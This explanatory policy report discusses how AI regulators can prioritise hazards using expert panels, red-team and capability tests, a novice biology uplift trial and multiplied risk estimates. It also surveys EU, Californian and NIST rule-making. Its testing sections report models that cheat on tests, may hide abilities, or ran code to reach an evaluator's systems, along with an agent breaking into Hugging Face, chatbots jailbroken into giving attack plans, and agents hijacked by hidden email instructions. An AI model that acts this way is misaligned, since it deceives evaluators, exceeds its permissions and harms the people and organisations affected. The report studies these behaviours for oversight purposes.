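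For a 1990 study of severe accidents at five reactors, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked panels of specialists to judge matters such as how a containment building would fail, which nobody could test at full scale on a working plant.

In both cases, the experts estimated one physical quantity at a time and had years of measurements to draw on. An AI regulator could copy this by breaking a risk into steps. Suppose criminals make 10,000 ransomware attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The annual loss is $100 million. If experts think an AI model would raise the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to $150 million. The agency could later compare the 3% with insurers' records, and if the forecast was wrong, it would know which step to correct.

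*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that experts found it hard to give numerical estimates. One expert seemed to ignore the starting value for a step and gave a number three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every test task, regardless of difficulty. Experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. An agency would need to train its experts first and ask them about odd answers before using those answers.

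It would also need to find the experts. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that useful estimates require knowledge of both AI development and a field like virology, and that very few people have both. Some researchers have tried using language models as simulated experts. The models' estimates closely follow those of human experts, but this doesn't show that they are accurate, because the accuracy of the human experts is unknown.

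Experts may also give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out. The Delphi panel finished in November 2025, before OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. If the team repeated the survey now, the rating for AI systems that pursue their own goals might well rise, and some of that rise would be justified. An agency could ask the same questions every year and have panellists explain any change in their ratings.

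### What an agency can use the ranking for

An agency can use the ranking to sort hazards into broad groups. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and power centralisation are in the top five by both severity and top concern, so their place in the first group doesn't depend on an exact percentage. An agency shouldn't treat 3.49 as worse than 3.44, or drop a hazard because its chance of catastrophe is 9% rather than 10%.

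A hazard in the first group shouldn't necessarily be the first to get a standard. The team didn't ask what any measure would cost or whether it would work, and no product test could do much about power centralisation.

The survey also shows what experts disagree about. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, both of which are hidden by an average. In the Delphi study, panellists agreed most readily about extremes, reaching consensus on 81% of "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of "moderately vulnerable" ratings.

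Saeri and colleagues distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. An agency could collect data to settle a mostly factual question, such as how exposed schools are to faulty AI tutors, but more data won't settle a question that is largely about values, such as whether a cloud company should answer for harm done by AI agents on its servers. The panel was fairly clear about responsibility in general, putting most of it on the developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, although it judged users and the public to be the most vulnerable.

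Disagreements about facts can help an agency choose what to measure. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at 1% and another at 40%, staff can ask each what evidence would change their estimate. Both might name the same experiment, such as testing whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts estimate risk from a model's test results. Judging by the project with 22 participants, no single result is likely to resolve the two experts' disagreement, so the agency should choose measurements it could act on whichever expert is right.

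## Red-team and capability tests as evidence of hazard

An agency can get some of those measurements by testing AI models before anyone is harmed. Testers use three main methods to answer different questions.

In *red-teaming*, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Dille (2026), in *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*, reports that federal investigators developed detailed attack plans with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, whose safeguards failed to stop them. One success proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often users get such answers or how many of them would act on one.

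A *capability test* measures whether a model can do a particular task, such as finding a flaw in a program, and usually gives a success rate. An *uplift trial* randomly assigns people to work with or without a model and compares their results to measure how much the model helps them.

None of these methods measures how often harm would occur, which also depends on how many people would misuse the model and what other obstacles they would face. Toxicity tests have the same limit. If rats fall ill at a certain dose, the EPA knows the chemical is a hazard before anyone has measured workers' exposure to it.

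Toxicologists often use high doses, because a low dose might show no effect in a few dozen animals. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, similarly tests models "under deliberately permissive conditions", with internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. The report also disclosed that agents in one such test had acted against real people and organisations. The EPA can compare workers' exposure with the dose that rats tolerated, but AI regulators have no agreed way to turn a test score into a tolerable level of use.

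### Results from government testers

AISI has a suite of 95 short cybersecurity tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on the expert tier:

| Model | Developer | Pass rate on expert tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
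| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

No model could complete a task at this level before April 2025, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), a summary of an AISI blog post. AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

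To measure the pace of change, AISI estimates the length of the longest tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase a year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling every eight months, or less than a threefold increase a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend.

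AISI compares models' answers to biology and chemistry questions with those of people who have a doctorate or similar experience. These experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By AISI's December 2025 report, the best models had far surpassed them in biology and were catching up fast in chemistry. AISI cautions that matching the help a researcher can give in a laboratory takes far more than knowledge.

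The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. It was about eight months behind the most capable models on a broad set of tests. AISI found a smaller gap in cybersecurity, where the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

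Knowing the size of this gap is useful to a regulator because safeguards are much harder to enforce on an open-weight model, which people can run on their own computers, where the company that made it can't block dangerous requests. If the four-to-seven-month gap also applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November, long before a standard that took two years to write would be ready.

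### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI models help beginners with laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

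For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training and a four-hour course in using AI models, but no biology instruction. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The difference came closest to statistical significance in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have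 somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help at all, but better evidence against a very large effect.

The participants' experience may help explain why high test scores didn't carry over to the lab. Models often gave wrong technical details, which a beginner may not recognise as wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to do things by hand. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

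The effect may be larger with newer models or more practiced users, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. On the other hand, the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which someone working alone would have to obtain.

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were closest, at 8% and 16%, though the groups of forecasters were too small for these differences to be reliable. An agency that had relied on the virologists would have greatly overestimated what beginners could do, with or without AI.

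### Threats to validity

A test can miss an ability because of weak elicitation, meaning that the testers didn't draw the ability out. They may write poor instructions, leave out useful tools or stop the model too soon. In the biology trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Every score should therefore be treated as a minimum estimate of the model's ability, but a regulator who wants to know whether a model is safe needs a maximum. Testers can get closer to one by trying at least as hard as a likely attacker would and by publishing how much effort they made. Even so, a team with a few weeks can't try everything that millions of users will try after release.

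Mythos Preview finished the network simulation in three of its ten attempts. If each attempt is independent and has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, in three attempts and 97% in ten. The 30% figure is more relevant to an attacker whom the victim would notice and lock out after one failure, and the 97% figure to one who can keep trying unseen. Because the test had only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%.

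Limits on computing have a similar effect. AISI's estimate of a doubling every 4.7 months assumes a limit of 2.5 million tokens, or chunks of text, per task. Scores can also change with the details of the test. AppSec Adventures gives Mythos Preview 73% on expert tasks, while Digital Watch later gave 68.6%. This gap is larger than the one between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so a regulator shouldn't rank two models on a difference of three points. Testers can deal with much of this by publishing the number of attempts, the budget and the margin of error.

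**Models that recognise or exploit a test.** A model that can tell it is being tested might behave more cautiously than it would with real users, or hide an ability. It might also cheat, which would make it look more capable than it is. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating and says its counts are minimums, because the monitor may miss some cases. In one cybersecurity test that a setup error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems.

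Testers can read the records of what a model did for signs that it recognized a test, and they can make tests look more like ordinary use. A model is probably less likely to recognize an uplift trial, because beginners' questions about laboratory work look like any student's. None of these measures would reliably catch a model that deliberately did badly, so a low score from a capable model deserves more checking than a high one.

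**Testers with an interest in the result.** A developer that chooses and pays its own testers can pick friendly ones or limit what they examine. The biology trial had a version of this problem, because one of its funders, the developers' Frontier Model Forum, had a representative on the advisory board. But Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance, an independent statistician assigned the participants, and the funders had no authority over the design. Safeguards like these protect a result better than a promise of independence, because outsiders can check them.

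Government testers also have interests in what they find. In 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the American models ahead on almost every measure, according to GovCon Exec, a trade news site. NIST announced the results with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". Another country's regulator might reasonably want its own tests, although the statement doesn't make the measurements wrong and AISI has also found Chinese open-weight models behind.

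CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

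Agencies have good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of how testers got past a safeguard could help others do the same, and companies that cooperate voluntarily might stop if every result became public. But an agency can still publish which model it tested, when, with what kind of test and with what broad result. Otherwise, other regulators can't tell whether a model passed, failed or was never tested. Common methods would also help regulators compare results. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* reports that government bodies in an international network of ten members have agreed on a list of key practices for automated tests, along with questions they haven't settled.

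### From a test score to a risk estimate

To rank a hazard, an agency needs to know what a test result implies about harm. One approach is to ask experts how their estimate of a risk would change if a model passed a particular test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that did this with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. Participants estimated how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028.

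The experts' median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the researchers asked them to suppose that an AI model had matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, the test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, written with 57 virologists. Most participants expected a model to match the best team only after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

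Taken literally, this means the risk was already five times the baseline when the study came out. Later evidence suggests the figure was too high. The AI group in the biology trial could use o3, and the trial found no significant benefit on its main measure. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters after o3 had passed the virology test, and the median estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%. Of those forecasters, 65 answered again after learning the trial's results, and their median fell to 0.2%.

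The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants, and Parry and colleagues also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The experts in the first study may have imagined that a model good enough to pass the test would have many other abilities. Once a model had passed, people could see what it could and couldn't do. An agency that uses forecasts like these should ask its experts again when the condition is met, before acting on their earlier answer.

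The first study also covered remedies. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against *jailbreaks* (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. DNA screening isn't an AI standard, so an AI regulator might reduce this risk most by persuading another agency to act.

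*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* applies a similar method to cybercrime. Experts started from a 25% chance that a criminal group already inside a company's systems would succeed in creating malware. They then re-estimated that chance for each of five increasingly difficult puzzles, assuming it was the hardest one an AI model could reliably solve. Their estimates were 30–35% for the models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood the task.

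*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* extended this work to nine types of attack. For seven of them, the estimated harm was higher with the AI models of the time than without. Experts disagreed more as the tasks became harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable models, which worry regulators most. The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that the EU's code of practice tells companies to use "state of the art" methods for this kind of modelling, although experts don't agree on what those are.

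### A chain of multiplied probabilities

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that somebody acting alone, or in a very small group, will deliberately start an epidemic in a given year, and breaks that risk into steps. Righetti assumes that future AI models help 10% more science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory, and also help with planning. Where AI changes an estimate, the table gives the figures without and with AI.

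| Group | Number of people | Could do the laboratory work | Would overcome the other obstacles | Would try in a given year | Expected attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory doctorate | 150,000 | 20%, then 40% | 67% | 0.3 per million | 0.0060, then 0.0121 |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1%, then 11% | 26% | 0.03, then 0.06 per million | 0.0016, then 0.0343 |
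| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, then 1% | 26% | 0.01, then 0.02 per million | 0.0005, then 0.0104 |

For science graduates without AI, the calculation is 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.03 ÷ 1 million, or about 0.0016 attacks a year. Across the three groups, the total is 0.0081 attacks a year without AI and 0.0568 with it. Righetti estimates that 20% of attacks would lead to an epidemic, so the annual chance of one is about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. Righetti's own simulations, which allow for uncertainty at every step, give 0.15% and 1.05%.

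A laboratory trial could measure only part of what causes this increase. Righetti also assumes that more people in the two larger groups would try if they knew AI improved their chances, and so doubles their rate of attempts. Without that doubling, the chance with AI would be about 0.7%.

The uncertainty grows with each step of Righetti's estimate. The 90% range for the number of people able to make a virus without AI is 23,000 to 405,000, an 18-fold spread. The range for the annual chance of an epidemic is 0.02% to 1.4%, a 70-fold spread. The range for expected deaths a year is 146 to 35,000, a 240-fold spread.

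Suppose that a chain has five steps, and the estimate for each could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out. On a logarithmic scale, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the product of the five estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12, in either direction. If the errors all point the same way, for example because the same experts overestimated every step, the product could be wrong by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

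A single overall guess would have the same uncertainty but hide it. If an agency estimates each step in a chain, it can be more confident about how much AI changes the risk than about the risk itself, because some uncertain steps are the same with and without AI. The 20% chance that an attack leads to an epidemic, for example, cancels out when the agency divides one result by the other. But the agency needs to know the risk itself to compare this hazard with fraud or unsafe cars, and that estimate is very uncertain. The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's work put the annual chance at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, after seeing Righetti's own estimates.

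The biology trial partially checks Righetti's scenario. A rough calculation from the trial's counts suggests that mid-2025 models were unlikely to have raised the completion rate by more than about seven percentage points, while the scenario needs an increase of ten points. However, the trial's tasks were simpler than making an influenza virus. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected about 7% of the AI group to succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If a repeat found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Repeating the trial with current models would therefore be a good use of an agency's testing budget.

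### Reporting flaws in AI models

Outside researchers also find failures in AI models. In software security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately, so the maker can prepare a patch before the public CVE record comes out. *FLARE-AI* (2026) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI, and argues that existing arrangements offer no precedent for many cases specific to machine learning.

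*Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) explains why the CVE catalogue of software flaws is poorly suited to attacks on AI. The catalogue mostly covers software that other people can inspect, so they can confirm a flaw. AI companies often keep their models and training data secret, and a researcher may be unable to demonstrate a flaw without revealing one or the other.

Many attacks also work on any model of the same general type. When GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four chatbots, they might have found one shared flaw or four separate ones. If a flaw is shared, it isn't obvious which company should take responsibility for it. Software makers have the same problem when they use a common component, and security teams have procedures for coordinating several companies. But in those cases somebody usually maintains the faulty component and can repair it.

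A patch can often close a hole in a program completely, but retraining a chatbot usually makes a bad answer less likely without ruling it out. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 5 of 100 tests before retraining and in none of 100 afterward, the true rate after retraining could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. A software catalogue can record the version that contains the fix, but a catalogue of AI flaws would need to record a failure rate and a test that others could repeat.

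Databases of AI harm don't fill the gap. The OECD's common format for reporting AI incidents has 29 fields, including who suffered harm, but none describes the attacker or the weakness they used. Bieringer and colleagues conclude that adapting existing systems is "doomed to fail" and want an independent body to oversee reports of attacks on AI. The CVE system already covers the ordinary software around a model, such as programs that coordinate AI agents, so their conclusion seems too strong there. It is more convincing for the models themselves.

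Flaw reports could help a regulator even without a perfect catalogue. If researchers find the same failure in several companies' models, the regulator has a reason to write a standard and can start from the researchers' test.

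## Which AI risks rule-makers have put first

Governments have already chosen some AI hazards to deal with first. Records of harm explain only a few of these choices.

| Choice | What it puts first | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| EU list of high-risk uses (2024) | AI used on people in areas such as hiring, welfare and policing | Lawmakers' judgement |
| EU ban on sexual deepfake systems (2026) | AI that makes child abuse material, or sexual images of real people without consent | Recorded harm and political demand |
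| EU code of practice (2025) | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Expert opinion |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Disasters with mass casualties or very costly damage | Expert opinion and political compromise |
| NIST's work on AI agents (2026) | Attackers who take control of an agent | Tests, political demand and existing security standards |

### The EU's high-risk list

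The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, bans a few practices and sets tougher requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they belong to a product that the EU already regulates, such as a medical device. The others have specific uses listed in Annex III, such as scanning CVs. These uses fall under biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as welfare benefits, law enforcement, border control, and justice and elections. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, wrote the list based on their own judgement of which uses were dangerous.

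The European Commission can add a use to the list without a new law if the use falls within one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as those already there. *Article 7* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the criteria for judging that risk. The table applies four of them to software that helps landlords choose tenants. Some people told the Commission that the list doesn't clearly cover this software.

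| Criterion | What the Commission considers | Tenant-screening software |
|---|---|---|
| Extent of use | How widely people use it, or probably will | Unknown without data from landlords or software makers |
| Harm or concern | Whether it has caused harm, or reports raise significant concern | Rejected tenants may not know that software was involved |
| Dependence | Whether people can realistically opt out | Not if most local landlords use it |
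| Reversibility | Whether someone can easily correct the outcome | Difficult once another tenant has moved in |

Documented allegations can satisfy the harm criterion, so the Commission could act on a hazard with no confirmed incidents. The Commission must also consider how many people the system could harm and how badly, whether a person can override it, what good it does and whether existing law already deals with the problem. Unlike the EPA's points system for chemicals, the law gives these criteria no weights, so two officials could agree on every row of the table and still disagree about the result. The reversibility criterion also does little to distinguish between serious hazards, because any effect on health, safety or fundamental rights automatically counts as hard to reverse.

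### The first yearly review

The European Commission must review the AI Act's list of eight high-risk areas every year. The first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), used 3,791 incidents from the OECD's monitor, covering January 2024 to May 2025. Almost half were outside the AI Act or already covered by other EU law, and about 10% involved regulated products such as medical devices and self-driving cars. Commission staff examined about 30% of the incidents more closely, and a third of those, or roughly 380, probably fell within the eight areas.

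The Commission proposed no additions to the list. Many national governments thought changes were premature because the high-risk rules didn't apply yet. About 20% of the 547 respondents to a public consultation wanted additions. The other 80% includes people who skipped the question, whom the Commission counted as satisfied with the list.

Some of the Commission's reasoning didn't need incident data. It decided that traffic-offence cameras were less dangerous than the policing systems on the list because a traffic fine usually has milder consequences than a criminal case. Its reasoning for leaving most AI tutors for independent study off the list was weaker, because it relied partly on having found no incidents involving them. The OECD monitor collects news stories, which are unlikely to cover a pupil learning incorrect chemistry from an AI tutor.

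### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

The review found one gap in the Act's bans. They covered systems that manipulate people into harming themselves or others, but not systems that make sexual images of people who have no contact with the AI. Lawmakers added a ban on these systems through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The law cites the widespread use of these systems, the scale of the abuse, and the lasting harm to victims, particularly women.

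Public anger over cases like Grok's is a more likely cause of this than the incident review. The review can hardly have been the cause, because the Commission published it less than four weeks before the Parliament voted, and its sample ended months before Grok began producing thousands of such images an hour.

The ban covers systems that companies intend for this purpose, as well as other systems if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the company lacks reasonable safeguards. A regulator could therefore use red-team results as evidence before any victim complains.

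### Late standards

The high-risk list names uses of AI, but companies need harmonised standards to know exactly what to do about them. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these technical documents, and the EU recognises them in its official journal. If a company follows one, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2025. The two bodies missed both deadlines, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they said they would skip the final vote on any draft that did well in public consultation and leave the comments for the next edition. Companies may therefore have to follow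 a standard with known, unfixed faults.

In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard for the Act. The standard covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to check and document its own work. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation. The other standards for the Act were still in development that month.

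The order in which standards appear is a poor guide to danger. The quality management standard probably came first because companies have followed general quality management standards for decades. The committee has also published a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, but its risk management standard is still a draft. According to *AI Risk Management*, a summary of that draft by DIN, Germany's standards body, companies must set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the standard doesn't specify acceptable levels. One maker of hiring software could therefore accept ten times as many wrongful rejections as another, and both could comply. DIN took public comments on the draft until 11 November 2026.

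The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the Annex III uses, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In the published text, the European Union cites late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities as reasons. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only gained time and left the real problem, excessive demands on high-risk systems, unsolved.

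The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four. At that pace, the AI standards requested in 2023 would arrive in mid-2027, about six months before companies need them, instead of in 2029. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wants the process to be more open to the public.

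### Four risks in the code of practice

As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Their developers can sign a voluntary code of practice instead, though signing doesn't give them the same legal presumption. The code's safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks:

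- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

They must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch AI policy organisation, explains that the code starts with broad types of risk, including major accidents and harm to democracy, and then singles out these four.

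The choice rests mainly on expert opinion. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Act's preamble had already listed weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers that "international approaches" had identified. Nobody had recorded a mass-casualty attack that depended on an AI model, so the drafters couldn't rank these dangers by past harm. Later in 2025, the Delphi panel also put weapons and cyberattacks near the top, but it probably drew on much the same expert opinion.

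*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), published while the code was being drafted, surveyed 76 specialists on how well 27 safeguards work. Three stood out: sharing incident reports and security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release. All three would also give regulators evidence they lack.

When evidence is thin, the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) will often require developers to use the best available methods unless they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk with simpler ones. A lack of data therefore counts against the developer, as it does with a new medical device. But the developer also decides how much risk is acceptable, so it has a good deal of control over how strict the rule is in practice.

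### California and Congress

California's SB 53 covers three of the code's four risks and leaves out manipulation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
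- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. If a model only repeats a published chemistry textbook, its answer doesn't count, however dangerous the textbook is.

That exclusion reflects an earlier argument over evidence. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, saying that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He then asked a group of academics for advice, and SB 53 followed many of their recommendations. It mostly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach.

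Congress has not passed a comparable law. As of 4 December 2026, its members had put forward three major proposals, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on how much they would require:

| Proposal | Main difference |
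|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. Under each, the regulator's priorities would depend partly on what it could test. It could probably measure within weeks how much an AI system helps with a cyberattack, but not whether people lose skills after years of relying on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill, also not law, that would go much further by banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced AI development.

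### NIST and AI agents

NIST has focused on a narrower hazard, the security of AI agents. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in something it reads. For example, an email could contain instructions to forward the user's files to a stranger.

NIST has test evidence on the hijacking of AI agents. According to a March update from NIST (2026), CAISI staff built a copy of an office software suite, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and tried to hijack agents working in it. They also built a system that keeps altering an attack until it works. The system found strong attacks on leading models, and the staff concluded that standard security tests often make models look safer than they are.

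Existing standards made the work easier. NIST has a catalogue of security controls for government computer systems, and in January 2026 it published a draft outline for adapting them to AI. For instance, a rule that gives employees access only to the files they need could also apply to an AI agent. NIST has received about 400 responses to its questions about agent security and plans to publish guidelines.

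Political demand also influences NIST's priorities. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the agency work in more than 25 areas. The plan calls for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main guide to AI risk, although nobody had shown that misinformation had become less harmful. The European Commission, by contrast, has marked political disinformation for further monitoring.

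Agent security deserves early attention, and it covers more than hijacking. No outsider had hijacked the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face, so a defence against hidden instructions wouldn't have stopped it, though tighter limits on what the agent could reach might have.

### Should regulators wait for proof?

Newsom's view has supporters among researchers and investors. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), which opposes that view, quotes several of them. Bommasani and sixteen co-authors want strong evidence of a risk before governments adopt policies that would be hard to reverse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there is no past data to check them against. The online version also quotes Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen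 Horowitz, who wants regulators to keep to existing rules until they understand AI's "marginal risk", the harm it adds to what ordinary computers already make possible.

The best argument for waiting is that an early rule can target the wrong thing and still do harm. In the biology trial with 153 novices, AI models helped much less than forecasters expected. If a government had acted on those forecasts and banned chatbots from answering questions about laboratory work, students and researchers would have lost a useful tool, possibly for very little extra safety. The officials who created the ban would also have had little reason to admit the mistake.

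Casper and colleagues agree that evidence matters but argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Subtle bias is harder to measure than openly offensive answers, so researchers know less about it. A clean record may also be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch, and nine safe flights rule out, with 95% confidence, only a failure rate above 28%.

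They also compare calls for more evidence about AI to the way the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used doubt to delay regulation. This comparison is a weaker argument, because they picked cases in which the alarm turned out to be justified. They point out that five of Bommasani's group had company ties that the article didn't list. Those ties are a good reason to check the group's argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

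Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers can do with AI, such as a ban on a particular use, from rules that govern how developers work, such as a duty to keep records. They accept that thin evidence can justify delaying a ban, but they see it as a reason to require records sooner. They propose 15 rules of the second kind, including model registration, outside risk assessments, monitoring after release and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, they judged that the EU had nine of these in full and the United States had one.

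They call the cost of registering models practically negligible, but mandatory reporting takes up companies' and regulators' time, which is partly why NHTSA declined to collect reports of near misses. The 15 rules also apply regardless of the hazard, so an agency with ten staff would still have to decide which reports to read first.

The two sides agree on more than the quotations suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want a registry, tests, incident reports and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gives regulators no clear role in these. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether governments should force companies to provide the evidence.

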